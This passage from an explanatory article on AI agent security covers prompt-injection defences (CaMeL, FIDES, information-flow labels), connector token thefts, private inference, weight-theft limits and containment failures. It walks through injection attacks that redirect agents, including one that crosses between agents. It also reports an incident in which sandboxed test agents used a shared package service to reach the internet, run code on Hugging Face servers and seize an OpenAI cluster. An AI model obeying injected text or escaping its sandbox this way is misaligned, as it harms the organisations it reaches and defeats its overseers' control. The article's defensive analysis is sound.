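Willison gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the message. The address is treated as untrusted because it came from the email. A policy might allow the message to go to a known address and ask the user before sending it to any other. An attacker can't change the wording of the reminder, because the privileged model wrote it into the program before the program fetched the email.

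An attacker who manipulates the quarantined model can therefore change a value but can't add a line to the program. The changed value can still influence which existing line runs. If the program pays overdue invoices and files the rest, an attacker could trigger a payment by falsely marking an invoice as overdue. The guarantee also depends on the interpreter, the policy and the software that tags incoming data, which are all part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

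### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, Slack and a travel service. It also has 35 attack goals, which testers hide in the data tools return. Pairing each task with every attack goal in its setting gives 949 cases. The benchmark separately scores how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. The CaMeL paper says its approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo.

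*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also contributed to the original CaMeL work. The team divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

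On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost 13.4 points. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle results it will never see. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL was reasonably useful.

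With a strong model, CaMeL mainly protects against attacks that AgentDojo doesn't contain, so the benchmark measures CaMeL's drawbacks but misses most of its benefit. This makes the case for CaMeL look weakest with the strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's resistance, and attacks that adapt to their target have previously beaten defences that had near-perfect scores.

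The researchers also ran CaMeL without any security policies, so their figures measure the effect of fixing the program in advance. Nothing would have stopped an agent from using a swapped address within an unchanged program. Adding policies would close some of those gaps but would probably also block some legitimate tasks.

Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinating agent handles the records as data, as CaMeL requires, but then asks a third agent to send the summary and includes the text in the request. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the hidden instruction and adds an email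 to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data has some request that exposes it to this problem.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates the instruction from the data when one agent calls another. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but it lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

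*ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a different defence, found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and prompting defences. CaMeL's programs are typically longer than an ordinary tool request. In CaMeL's original design, the interpreter checks policies only when it reaches a tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to verify programs before they run.

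### Following data with labels

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control (IFC), which labels data and restricts where it may go. A simple label records whether a piece of data is secret and whether it is trusted. Anything computed from several inputs is secret if any input is secret, and untrusted if any input is untrusted. *SPA* (2026) traces the secrecy rule to the Bell–LaPadula model and the trust rule to the Biba model.

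A more detailed label lists the people who may read the data and the people who may have influenced it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, combine such labels as follows. If *z* depends on *x* and *y*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*).

Only people who may read both inputs may read the result, and anyone who could have influenced either input could have influenced the result.

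Suppose that Ana tells her assistant: "Send the report to the address in Bob's message." Ana wrote the report, and Bob and Carol may read it. Bob's message quotes a paragraph from an outside supplier. The assistant plans four steps, which are to fetch the message, extract the address, fetch the report and send it. If the assistant also writes a cover note that draws on the report and the message, the labels are:

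| Data | Who may read it | Who may have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request and the plan | Ana | Ana |
| Report | Ana, Bob, Carol | Ana |
| Bob's message | Ana, Bob | Bob, the supplier |
| Address from the message | Ana, Bob | Bob, the supplier |
| Cover note | Ana, Bob | Ana, Bob, the supplier |

Suppose hidden text in the supplier's paragraph makes the quarantined model return the supplier's address instead of the intended one. The plan still has the same four steps in the same order, so checking only the plan would not reveal the change. The substituted address also has the same label that the intended one would have had.

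The outcome depends on the policy. One policy could allow data to go only to its permitted readers, which would stop the report from going to the supplier but let it go to Bob. If the hidden text instead gave the address of Carol, another permitted reader, the report would go to her, which is a mistake but not a leak. A second policy could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. That would stop the attack, but it would also block the legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted message.

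Even the first policy can block what Ana wants. For example, Bob might ask her to send the report to his accountant, who isn't on the list of readers. The system would treat the accountant's address the same way as the supplier's, since both are outside addresses from the same message. Somebody has to decide whether to allow it, and the system can at least show Ana the actual address when it asks.

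*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyses a similar case in a formal model of agents. The injected text can't change the outgoing message's subject or body, and the recipient's address keeps its untrusted label.

### Label explosion

Labels only ever become more restrictive. If Ana's assistant reads three documents, one she shares with Bob, one with Carol and one with Dev, only Ana may read anything it writes afterwards. A language model mixes all its inputs, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a system can currently only assume that the output depends on every one of them. In what is called label explosion, or label creep, every piece of data eventually carries every label, and the labels no longer help to separate safe requests from dangerous ones.

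Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated systems that varied in size, the kinds of agents they used and how those agents were connected. They found that some designs reduce the loss of usefulness but that design alone can't prevent it. The simulation used a conservative form of IFC, so more precise tracking might preserve more usefulness.

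An ordinary agent that uses trust labels has to treat its whole conversation as untrusted as soon as it reads one email. Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that slows this label explosion by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The conversation stays trusted, and the model can still pass the variable to another tool.

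The researchers compared the two on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

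FIDES recovered only a small part of the performance lost to the checks. It did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks, where the policies let many tools run in an untrusted conversation and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. Both models are now old, and the CaMeL results suggest that newer ones would lose less performance.

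The attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without checks and never against FIDES with checks. The second result depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. Across all the agents they tested, the discounted cases included messages that the policy allowed and attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions. Someone who receives a falsified summary might count that as a successful attack.

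Labels also don't track information revealed by the agent's behaviour. If an assistant books a public meeting room only when Ana's private diary is free, onlookers can infer from the booking that she is free. Costa and colleagues' proven guarantee doesn't cover this kind of leak. Preventing it would essentially mean barring an agent from any publicly visible action after it had read a secret, which they consider too restrictive.

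More precise tracking can also slow label explosion. Costa and colleagues describe a method that works out which messages influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from only those messages. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly individual tokens influence each other. In one version, a language model uses those estimates to make the final decision. The labels stay useful for longer, but an attacker can now try to fool the model, as with a filter.

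### Declassification and endorsement

A usable system needs controlled exceptions to its rules. Declassification permits a specific release of secret data, while endorsement lets the system treat specific untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Sending Ana's report to Bob's accountant could require both. If Ana confirms the address, she endorses it as the right destination. That doesn't make the accountant a permitted reader of the report, so she also has to declassify the report for him. A prompt with only the question "Is this the right address?" would cover the endorsement but not the declassification.

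FIDES can endorse data without human approval by limiting how much information the data can carry. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model needs some information from the emails to write the next step, so it sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no query and receives only the answer. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the meeting details into a variable. A hostile email can still cause the assistant to create a false calendar event, but it can't cause it to make a bank transfer instead.

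A yes-or-no answer carries a single bit, which leaves no room for a hidden instruction, but it can still do plenty of harm if it decides whether the company pays an invoice. The policy therefore has to account for what each answer would lead to as well as its length. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so the results above don't show how well restricting answers works.

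*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a content checker for one common exception, when an agent tries to send sensitive records to an unknown recipient. The checker compares the outgoing text with all the records that may have gone into it, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references that a filter with access only to the message would miss. The system uses the checker only when its firm rules don't decide the case, so a wrong judgement affects fewer cases.

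Labels would also help with memory if they stayed attached to saved notes. The note that SpAIware planted in ChatGPT's memory would have carried an untrusted label into every later conversation, and a policy could have stopped it from determining where the app sent data. *SPA* applies this kind of control to agents that persist from one request to the next.

### Tasks that depend on instructions in the data

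All these designs require the user's request to contain enough information to decide what to do, but many useful requests don't. A user may ask an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, or install a program by following its manual. A system that ignores every instruction in the data fails at these tasks.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the tools return. By their percentages, it does in 20 of the 97 tasks, including 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocked most of the actions this required. The researchers count such failures as intended because an attacker could have written the file, but a user trying to pay a bill would disagree.

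The loss of usefulness can be large for coding agents. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer for a coding agent, a quarantined model turns outside documentation into a strict list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. The agent never sees an explanation or an example, so it would probably struggle with any library whose function names don't make their use obvious.

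One partial solution is for the user to approve a short list of possible actions in advance, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email, so that the data determines only which of them the system takes. Another is to give more authority to instructions from a known source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation from an authenticated maintainer might justify a less restrictive label, but warns that a signature proves a text's origin but not its safety. An attacker can steal a maintainer's account, and an honest maintainer can quote text from an untrusted source.

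A third approach would let the agent follow new instructions, but with fewer permissions. Web browsers do something similar with scripts. A site's owner can list the sources from which scripts may load, and the browser can confine outside content to a restricted frame. One problem with doing this for agents is establishing where an instruction came from. Christodorescu and colleagues point out another, which is that nobody sets the rules for an agent as a site's owner does, because the user types one sentence and expects the agent to find out the rest.

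### From a request to a policy

According to Willison, the CaMeL paper concedes that users must write and maintain the policies that the interpreter enforces, and that people who face too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything. After two decades in application security, Willison still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's cloud permission system, and he is nervous about asking ordinary users to do this work.

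It would be easier if software could derive the policy from the request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets the standard that the derived policy should allow an action exactly when the original words would have allowed it, in every situation the agent can reach. Nobody can fully check this, because the original words are ambiguous. Ana's request doesn't specify which version of the report she means or whether Bob may name somebody else's address. A company rule against sharing "sensitive" data doesn't define "sensitive".

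The paper divides the problem into three parts: defining terms such as "sensitive" and "trusted site", comparing the policy with the request reliably enough to be useful, and limiting how far the two can differ, including when the task changes along the way. Existing systems typically have a language model write the policy and don't validate the result. If that model receives only the user's request, outside content can't influence the policy, but the model can still misinterpret the request, and the interpreter will then enforce the mistaken policy every time.

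Some policies don't need translating for each request. An administrator can decide once that reports go only to their permitted readers, and the rule will cover Ana's request and thousands of others. This rule is less precise than a policy written for the task, since it would let the report go to Carol by mistake if she is allowed to read it. For a company that wants to use IFC now, a few general rules like this are probably the most realistic place to start.

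### Use in products

There is little public evidence that mainstream products separate reading from deciding in this way. The published results for CaMeL and FIDES come from benchmarks, and the FIDES tutorial released by Microsoft's researchers isn't evidence that Copilot uses it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes Claude Code as combining a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox. These controls can stop a bad command, but they don't keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses commands. In the attack on Cowork through an approved domain, the model that read the malicious file also chose to upload the user's other files.

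One obstacle is that these designs need tools with clear meanings. A policy can specify who may receive the output of `send_email`, but it can do little to restrict a click at a certain point on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a possible solution for browser agents called ceLLMate, which checks the requests that the browser sends to a website. These requests show what a click does. The system relies on website developers to supply information about the requests, so it will work best on sites whose owners cooperate.

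Narrow products can already use the simpler patterns. The imaginary shop could handle "Where is my parcel?" with an action selector. The model would choose "delivery status" from a fixed list, and ordinary software would look up the signed-in customer's record and fill in a standard reply. A hidden instruction could at most make the model choose a different item from the list. Unusual complaints would still need a person or a less restricted agent. If the shop uses an agent for those, attackers will write unusual complaints to reach it, so the shop has to limit that agent as strictly as if it handled every case.

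## When the provider, a connector or the model supply is compromised

An owner who limits what an agent can do still depends on companies they don't control. The imaginary shop sends every case to a model provider, and another supplier may hold the tokens that connect the assistant to the shop's accounts. An attacker who breaks into one of those suppliers could attack the shop without hiding instructions in an email.

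### Stolen connector tokens

In August 2025 an attacker stole data from companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many had linked Drift to Salesforce, which stores customer records. For each link, Drift kept tokens issued under OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in another without the user's password. The attacker stole the tokens, and Salesforce accepted them as if Drift had sent them.

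*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker counted the records of each type, exported them in bulk and searched them for passwords and cloud access keys that might open further systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's active tokens on 20 August. On 28 August the investigators reported that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email connector to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. They now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google's team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

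The break-in had begun months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that the attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

A similar attack hit Klue, a market intelligence company, in June 2026. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that runs Klue's connectors. The code collected customers' tokens, including those for Salesforce. Salesforce warned Klue the next day, and Klue shut down the affected parts of the service that morning. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the victims included the security companies Huntress and Tanium.

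In the reach graph, whoever controls a token store reaches everything that any of its tokens opens:

R(store) = R(*t*₁) ∪ R(*t*₂) ∪ … ∪ R(*t*ₙ).

Each customer's own threat model contains only one of these tokens, but attackers go after the store because it holds them all.

Encrypting the stored tokens would have done little at Klue, where the attacker's code ran inside the service, because the service has to decrypt a token to use it. Short-lived access tokens would not have helped much in either attack, because both attackers also took refresh tokens, which a service exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

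Salesforce could also accept a supplier's tokens only from the supplier's own network addresses. This check would probably have stopped much of the Drift theft, because most of the addresses that Larsen and colleagues link to the attacker belong to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It would not have done so if the attacker had switched to working from inside Drift's cloud environment. The check would have failed at Klue, because the suspicious activity came from Klue's own service.

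In both cases, limits on the account that the token opens would still have applied. If a connector can read only sales contacts, or export only a thousand records a day, someone who steals its token faces the same limits. Companies can also keep passwords out of support cases, since the investigators think the Drift attacker mainly wanted credentials.

A supplier that a company never chose can also expose it. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) describes an attack on the hosting company Vercel that came through Context.ai, an AI tool that one employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google work account and from there read settings that Vercel's customers had not marked as sensitive, even though Vercel encrypted all customer settings in storage. A safer default would treat every setting as secret until somebody marks it otherwise.

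Keys to AI providers are also worth stealing. On 16 October 2026 an attacker broke into the console that OpenCode, a coding tool, uses to manage its users' provider keys. Some users reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). A spending cap set at the provider would have limited the loss.

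Connector tokens are one of several things that suppliers keep out of the user's sight:

| Part | What a compromise exposes | Design that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Connector's token store | Whatever any customer's token opens | Narrow accounts and export limits in the connected services |
| Inference servers, which run the model | Requests and answers as they pass through; the attacker may also alter the answers | Private inference |
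| Stored conversations | Everything the provider has kept | Short retention; storage and keys that the customer holds |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | A permanent copy of the model, without the provider's safeguards | Encryption; limits on outbound traffic |
| Outside software and the model as delivered | Whatever the tampered part can reach | Independent builds; keeping credentials away from the model |

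### How private inference works

Encryption protects a request on its way to the provider, but the server has to decrypt it to run the model, because methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. In an ordinary service, an administrator who logs in during an outage could copy the decrypted requests, and so could a thief with the administrator's password.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a description that the company published before the system's launch, explains how Apple handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. A request goes through these steps:

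1. The phone leaves out details that identify the user and adds a single-use credential. The credential uses a blind signature, which lets Apple confirm that a request is valid without learning whose it is.
2. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address from Apple.
3. A load balancer, which shares work out between servers, offers the phone a small set of servers without knowing who is asking.
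4. The phone checks that each server has a valid certificate and runs software listed in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
6. The server deletes the user's data.

Apple calls this stateless computation because no personal data should outlast the answer. The server also encrypts its disk with random keys that it replaces at every restart, so it can't read any old data that a bug left behind.

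Apple also wanted technical mechanisms to enforce its guarantees, instead of relying on promises about how staff behave. The load balancer and the relay never hold a key to the request, so compromising them doesn't reveal its contents. The servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and only measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave them. This rule against privileged access applies even during an outage, when engineers would most like to inspect the servers.

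Apple also assumes that somebody will break into a server, perhaps by tampering with it physically, and tries to prevent the attacker from targeting a particular user. Suppose there are 1,000 servers and any given request is readable on 10 of them. If the load balancer chooses evenly, an attacker who controls one server can read at most 1% of requests. A user who sends 100 requests still has up to a 63% chance of exposing at least one, but the attacker can't choose whose requests to read and won't know who sent them unless the text identifies the user. An attacker who also controls the load balancer could steer more requests to the compromised server, so Apple makes it possible to check the balancer's choices statistically.

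### Attestation and its limits

The check in step 4 relies on attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software a computer is running. As the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that should never leave the hardware. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The phone accepts the server if the signature is valid and the hash is in the public log.

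Apple makes its software verifiable by recording releases in a log from which nobody can remove an entry without detection, and it promised to publish every release so that researchers can examine it. But it allowed itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so a phone may trust software that outsiders can't inspect yet. Attestation also doesn't show that the software is safe, because a server with a serious bug passes if the buggy release is in the log. The user still has to trust the software on the phone, which Apple also makes.

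Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for similar protection on cloud computers. Apple owns the model, the servers and the phone's software, so it mainly has to protect users from itself and from anyone who breaks into its systems. In the cloud design, the model's owner may rent computers from a cloud company, and the two don't fully trust each other. The design can protect the model's weights from the cloud company, users' data from the cloud company and the model's owner, or both the weights and the data.

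The model runs in an enclave, a protected area whose memory even the computer's operating system can't read. The weights stay encrypted until the enclave has proved what it is:

1. The enclave sends an attestation and a temporary public key to a key management service.
2. The service checks the attestation, encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
3. The enclave, which alone can decrypt this message, unlocks the weights.

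If the key service runs in the model owner's ordinary cloud account, an attacker who takes over the administrator's login can edit the policy and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave. Running the service on the owner's own machines prevents this but requires the owner to build it securely. The strictest option is to run it inside the enclave, so the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the research organisation RAND in effect requires this for models that need protection from the most capable attackers.

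User data gets the same protection only if the user's device encrypts it directly for the enclave. In a simpler design, the cloud company decrypts requests before passing them to the enclave, so it can read them. The enclave also doesn't protect anything an agent sends out through its tools, such as the text of a web search.

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI was still testing private inference with a few customers in November 2026.

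Enclaves also depend on hardware that academic researchers have broken. They have shown that someone with physical access to a server can extract secrets from enclaves by putting an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. Some attacks published in 2025 recovered the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can forge an attestation that a fake server is running approved software, and may not need access to the victim's machine. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from the threats these enclaves are designed to resist.

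Apple tries to make such attacks harder by photographing server components in high resolution at the factory, sealing the machines with a tamper switch and checking them again in the data centre. It also limits what one compromised server can read. Cloud customers who rely on attestation alone have no such limit, so it makes sense for them to accept attestations only from machines they can tie to a known data centre.

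### Stored conversations and customer-held keys

An attacker who controls an inference server for an hour sees an hour of requests, but one who reaches stored conversations may get weeks of them. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep prompts and responses for 30 days when customers used its most capable models. Some customers previously had zero data retention, under which Anthropic stored no prompts or responses. If a company sends these models 10,000 requests a day, 30 days of retention leaves 300,000 requests in storage.

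Anthropic wanted the data so it could detect misuse that isn't visible in any single request. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually. Anthropic had also seen an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. But many regulated companies couldn't accept another firm holding their data for a month.

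Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026, is Anthropic's middle ground between monitoring conversations and not retaining them. The customer keeps the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and automated software scans them for suspicious patterns. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs this software, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that gives the type of harm and identifies the transcripts involved but doesn't contain their text. Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the conversations.

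With this arrangement, a thief who copies Anthropic's storage doesn't get every customer's covered conversations. The thief would have to break into each customer's cloud account separately or compromise the scanning software. That software reads the conversations of every customer it scans, so it belongs to the trusted computing base. The customer's own account also has to be secure, and a small company may defend it less well than Anthropic would.

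For some stored data, such as chats and files, a company can supply only the encryption key and leave the data with Anthropic, but this gives less protection. A thief with a copy of the encrypted data can't read it, but an attacker who controls Anthropic's running service could probably use the key as the service does. Anthropic says that the customer's cloud provider logs every use of the key, so the customer could then spot unusual use and withdraw the key.

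Customer control makes it harder to deal with misuse by the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that flags go directly to the customer, whose staff handle them. This works if somebody has stolen the customer's credentials, but not if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse. Anthropic can't read the transcripts to check, so it has to judge from the alert and the customer's reply. An attacker who also controls the customer's cloud account might delete the evidence or ignore the alert.

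*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) reports that customers have seven calendar days to review the flagged transcripts and respond. The known Drift thefts from Salesforce took about ten days, so a company that used the full week would have stopped little of the theft. In its announcement, Anthropic stresses the need to connect activity across accounts but doesn't explain how the software would link an operation spread over several customers' separate stores.

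Sources seem to differ on what the customer's staff can read. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored safety data is in a protected format that staff can't read directly, but Abdullahi says they review the transcripts. Both can be true if the customer keeps its own readable logs, which would then be another copy to protect.

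The exclusions matter most for agents, because the system doesn't cover uploaded files, batch results, code-execution containers or session data from Anthropic's Managed Agents, where an agent's longer-lived data tends to be. A zero-retention promise also covers only the companies that make it. Abdullahi adds that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI providers, dropped three of them after researchers found that some prompts were exposed or went through undisclosed third parties.

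### Slowing the theft of model weights

A company can cancel a stolen token, but it can't cancel a stolen model. Whoever has the weights can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. The file is very large, however, which makes it possible to slow the theft by limiting how fast data can leave:

time = size / rate.

At a limit of one megabyte per second, a thief needs 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to send one terabyte (10¹² bytes). At 100 megabytes per second, the transfer takes under three hours. Storing each number in a quarter of the space, with some loss of quality, cuts the time at the slower rate to 2.9 days. The limit only delays the thief, so somebody has to notice the transfer and stop it in time.

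The limit must be high enough for legitimate traffic. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, at about 4 bytes per token, or 200 bytes a second. One megabyte per second is enough for 5,000 simultaneous users. A service with a million simultaneous users needs 200 megabytes per second, and a thief who could use all of that could steal the terabyte in 83 minutes.

A separate limit on each server helps if only one is compromised. A server with 500 users needs 100 kilobytes per second, and a limit at that rate would stretch the theft to about 116 days. But a million users need 2,000 such servers, and if the thief controls them all, each can send a different part of the file and the time falls back to 83 minutes. The servers therefore need separate credentials and administrators as well as separate limits. The limits don't slow someone who can change them or physically remove a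 backup disk.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth to protect its weights. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, citing an essay by chief executive Dario Amodei, reports that the company has since set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to strengthen this protection, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are the company's own statements, and the number of issues fixed doesn't show how long a theft would take.

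Encryption complements the bandwidth limit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every use of the key that decrypts the weights and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the model. They also warn that an insecure backup can defeat all of these protections.

### Tampered models and dependencies

An attacker can also change the software before anyone installs it. The compiler and other build tools are good targets, because malicious code added through them ends up in the official release. Attestation doesn't detect that code, because it only confirms that the server is running the official release.

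One defence is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. The model owner, the cloud company and an outside reviewer each build the enclave's software and compare the results, so tampering with only one of their build systems produces a mismatch. But if all three use the same compromised library or compiler, their files will match and all contain the fault. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend including as little outside software as possible. They cite a 2016 talk which showed that some enclave build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

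Checking the model itself is harder. A hash can show that the weights are the ones the developer released. But if someone poisoned the training data, the released weights may already contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Reviewers cannot look for it by reading the weights as they would source code, because the weights are billions of numbers.

Designers can still limit what a tampered model does by having the inference server return only text, while a separate system holds the credentials and controls which requested actions are carried out. Suppose an attacker controls the shop's model provider and writes all the model's answers. With the limited token, the database still releases only the record for each open case. Each day, the attacker gets 40 customers' details and can send 40 harmful replies, but can't reach the other 49,960 records.

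Giving each customer a separate memory would have contained the five-day attack, but it doesn't help here because the provider receives every record the model reads. Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model doesn't help either, because that model is itself compromised. Private inference could stop outsiders from reading the records on the provider's servers, but a tampered model inside the enclave could still write false replies.

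If the provider also runs the harness and stores the credentials, one break-in can expose all of them, and separating them from the model protects only against a bad model. A company can host these parts itself, as Anthropic now allows for Managed Agents. It then has to defend them against tampering, because a malicious library in the proxy that attaches credentials could use all of those credentials. An attacker did roughly this to Klue by adding code to its connector service.

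Anthropic is replacing some outside software with its own, which reduces the number of suppliers who could introduce malicious code. Claude is helping to write the replacements. If they enforce limits on Claude, a model that designers treat as untrusted is helping to build its own controls, so someone independent of Claude needs to review the code.

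## When the containment itself fails

An agent's limits hold only as long as the code that enforces them works, so reviewing that code matters. Designers can also apply the threat-modelling procedure to the boundary itself, by supposing that the sandbox, the proxy or the token service has failed and tracing what the agent could then reach. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to trace this after their agents had already got from test environments into other organisations' systems.

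### What the boundary depends on

The sandbox and the proxy clearly belong to the trusted computing base (TCB). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves most tools outside the TCB but includes any tool component that enforcement depends on. To find these components, a designer can assume that a component does whatever the agent asks, then check whether the agent gains anything the boundary should deny it.

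Shared services often fail this check. Suppose several sandboxed agents have no internet access but can all use an internal service that does. If the service carries out any request they send, they have internet access too. If they can store things in it, they can also leave each other messages. The service is therefore part of the boundary, even if it is only meant to supply software.

Containment can fail when programs outside the sandbox handle the agent's output. For example, a shop's AI assistant might create a spreadsheet in its sandbox, which a preview program on the company's server then opens. If the preview program has a flaw, an attacker could use a malicious file to gain that program's permissions. Chromium decodes site icons in its sandboxed rendering engine because of this risk.

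Custom code is a weak point because few people have attacked it. In the approved-domain attack on Cowork, the proxy Anthropic wrote failed while the mature components held. Skilled attackers were testing gVisor long before AI agents existed, so Anthropic concentrated its review of claude.ai on the newer parts around it.

OpenAI's experience shows the limits of that lesson. The component that failed there was Artifactory, JFrog's package manager, which OpenAI hosted itself, so buying a component clearly isn't enough. gVisor is built to confine hostile code, but a package manager mostly serves trusted developers, so years of ordinary use probably reveal less about how well it withstands an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends minimal, purpose-built components, which seems to contradict Anthropic's advice. A designer can follow both by leaving isolation to components that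 attackers have already tested and keeping the custom part small enough for reviewers to read in full.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access and installed software through Artifactory. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the designers relied heavily on the isolation. But many agents shared Artifactory, which had internet access, and they used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

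*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three principles that the design didn't meet:

- Complete mediation: the controls restricted the agents' direct connections, but not requests that the package service made for them.
- Secure information flow: storage that the agents could write to linked runs that should have been separate.
- Least privilege: permission to fetch packages gave the agents much broader network access than they needed.

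The package service had become a confused deputy. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Separately, they gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and obtained tokens for the service that held its cloud secrets. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

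The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public account of the earlier warnings and the later response therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment and now requires virtual machines for risky code. It is adding separate network limits in the sandbox and in the cluster around it, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxed agents can still reach. It is also moving software that a model's output could compromise into isolated sandboxes. This change would cover the shop's preview program.

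### Anthropic's unsealed test environments

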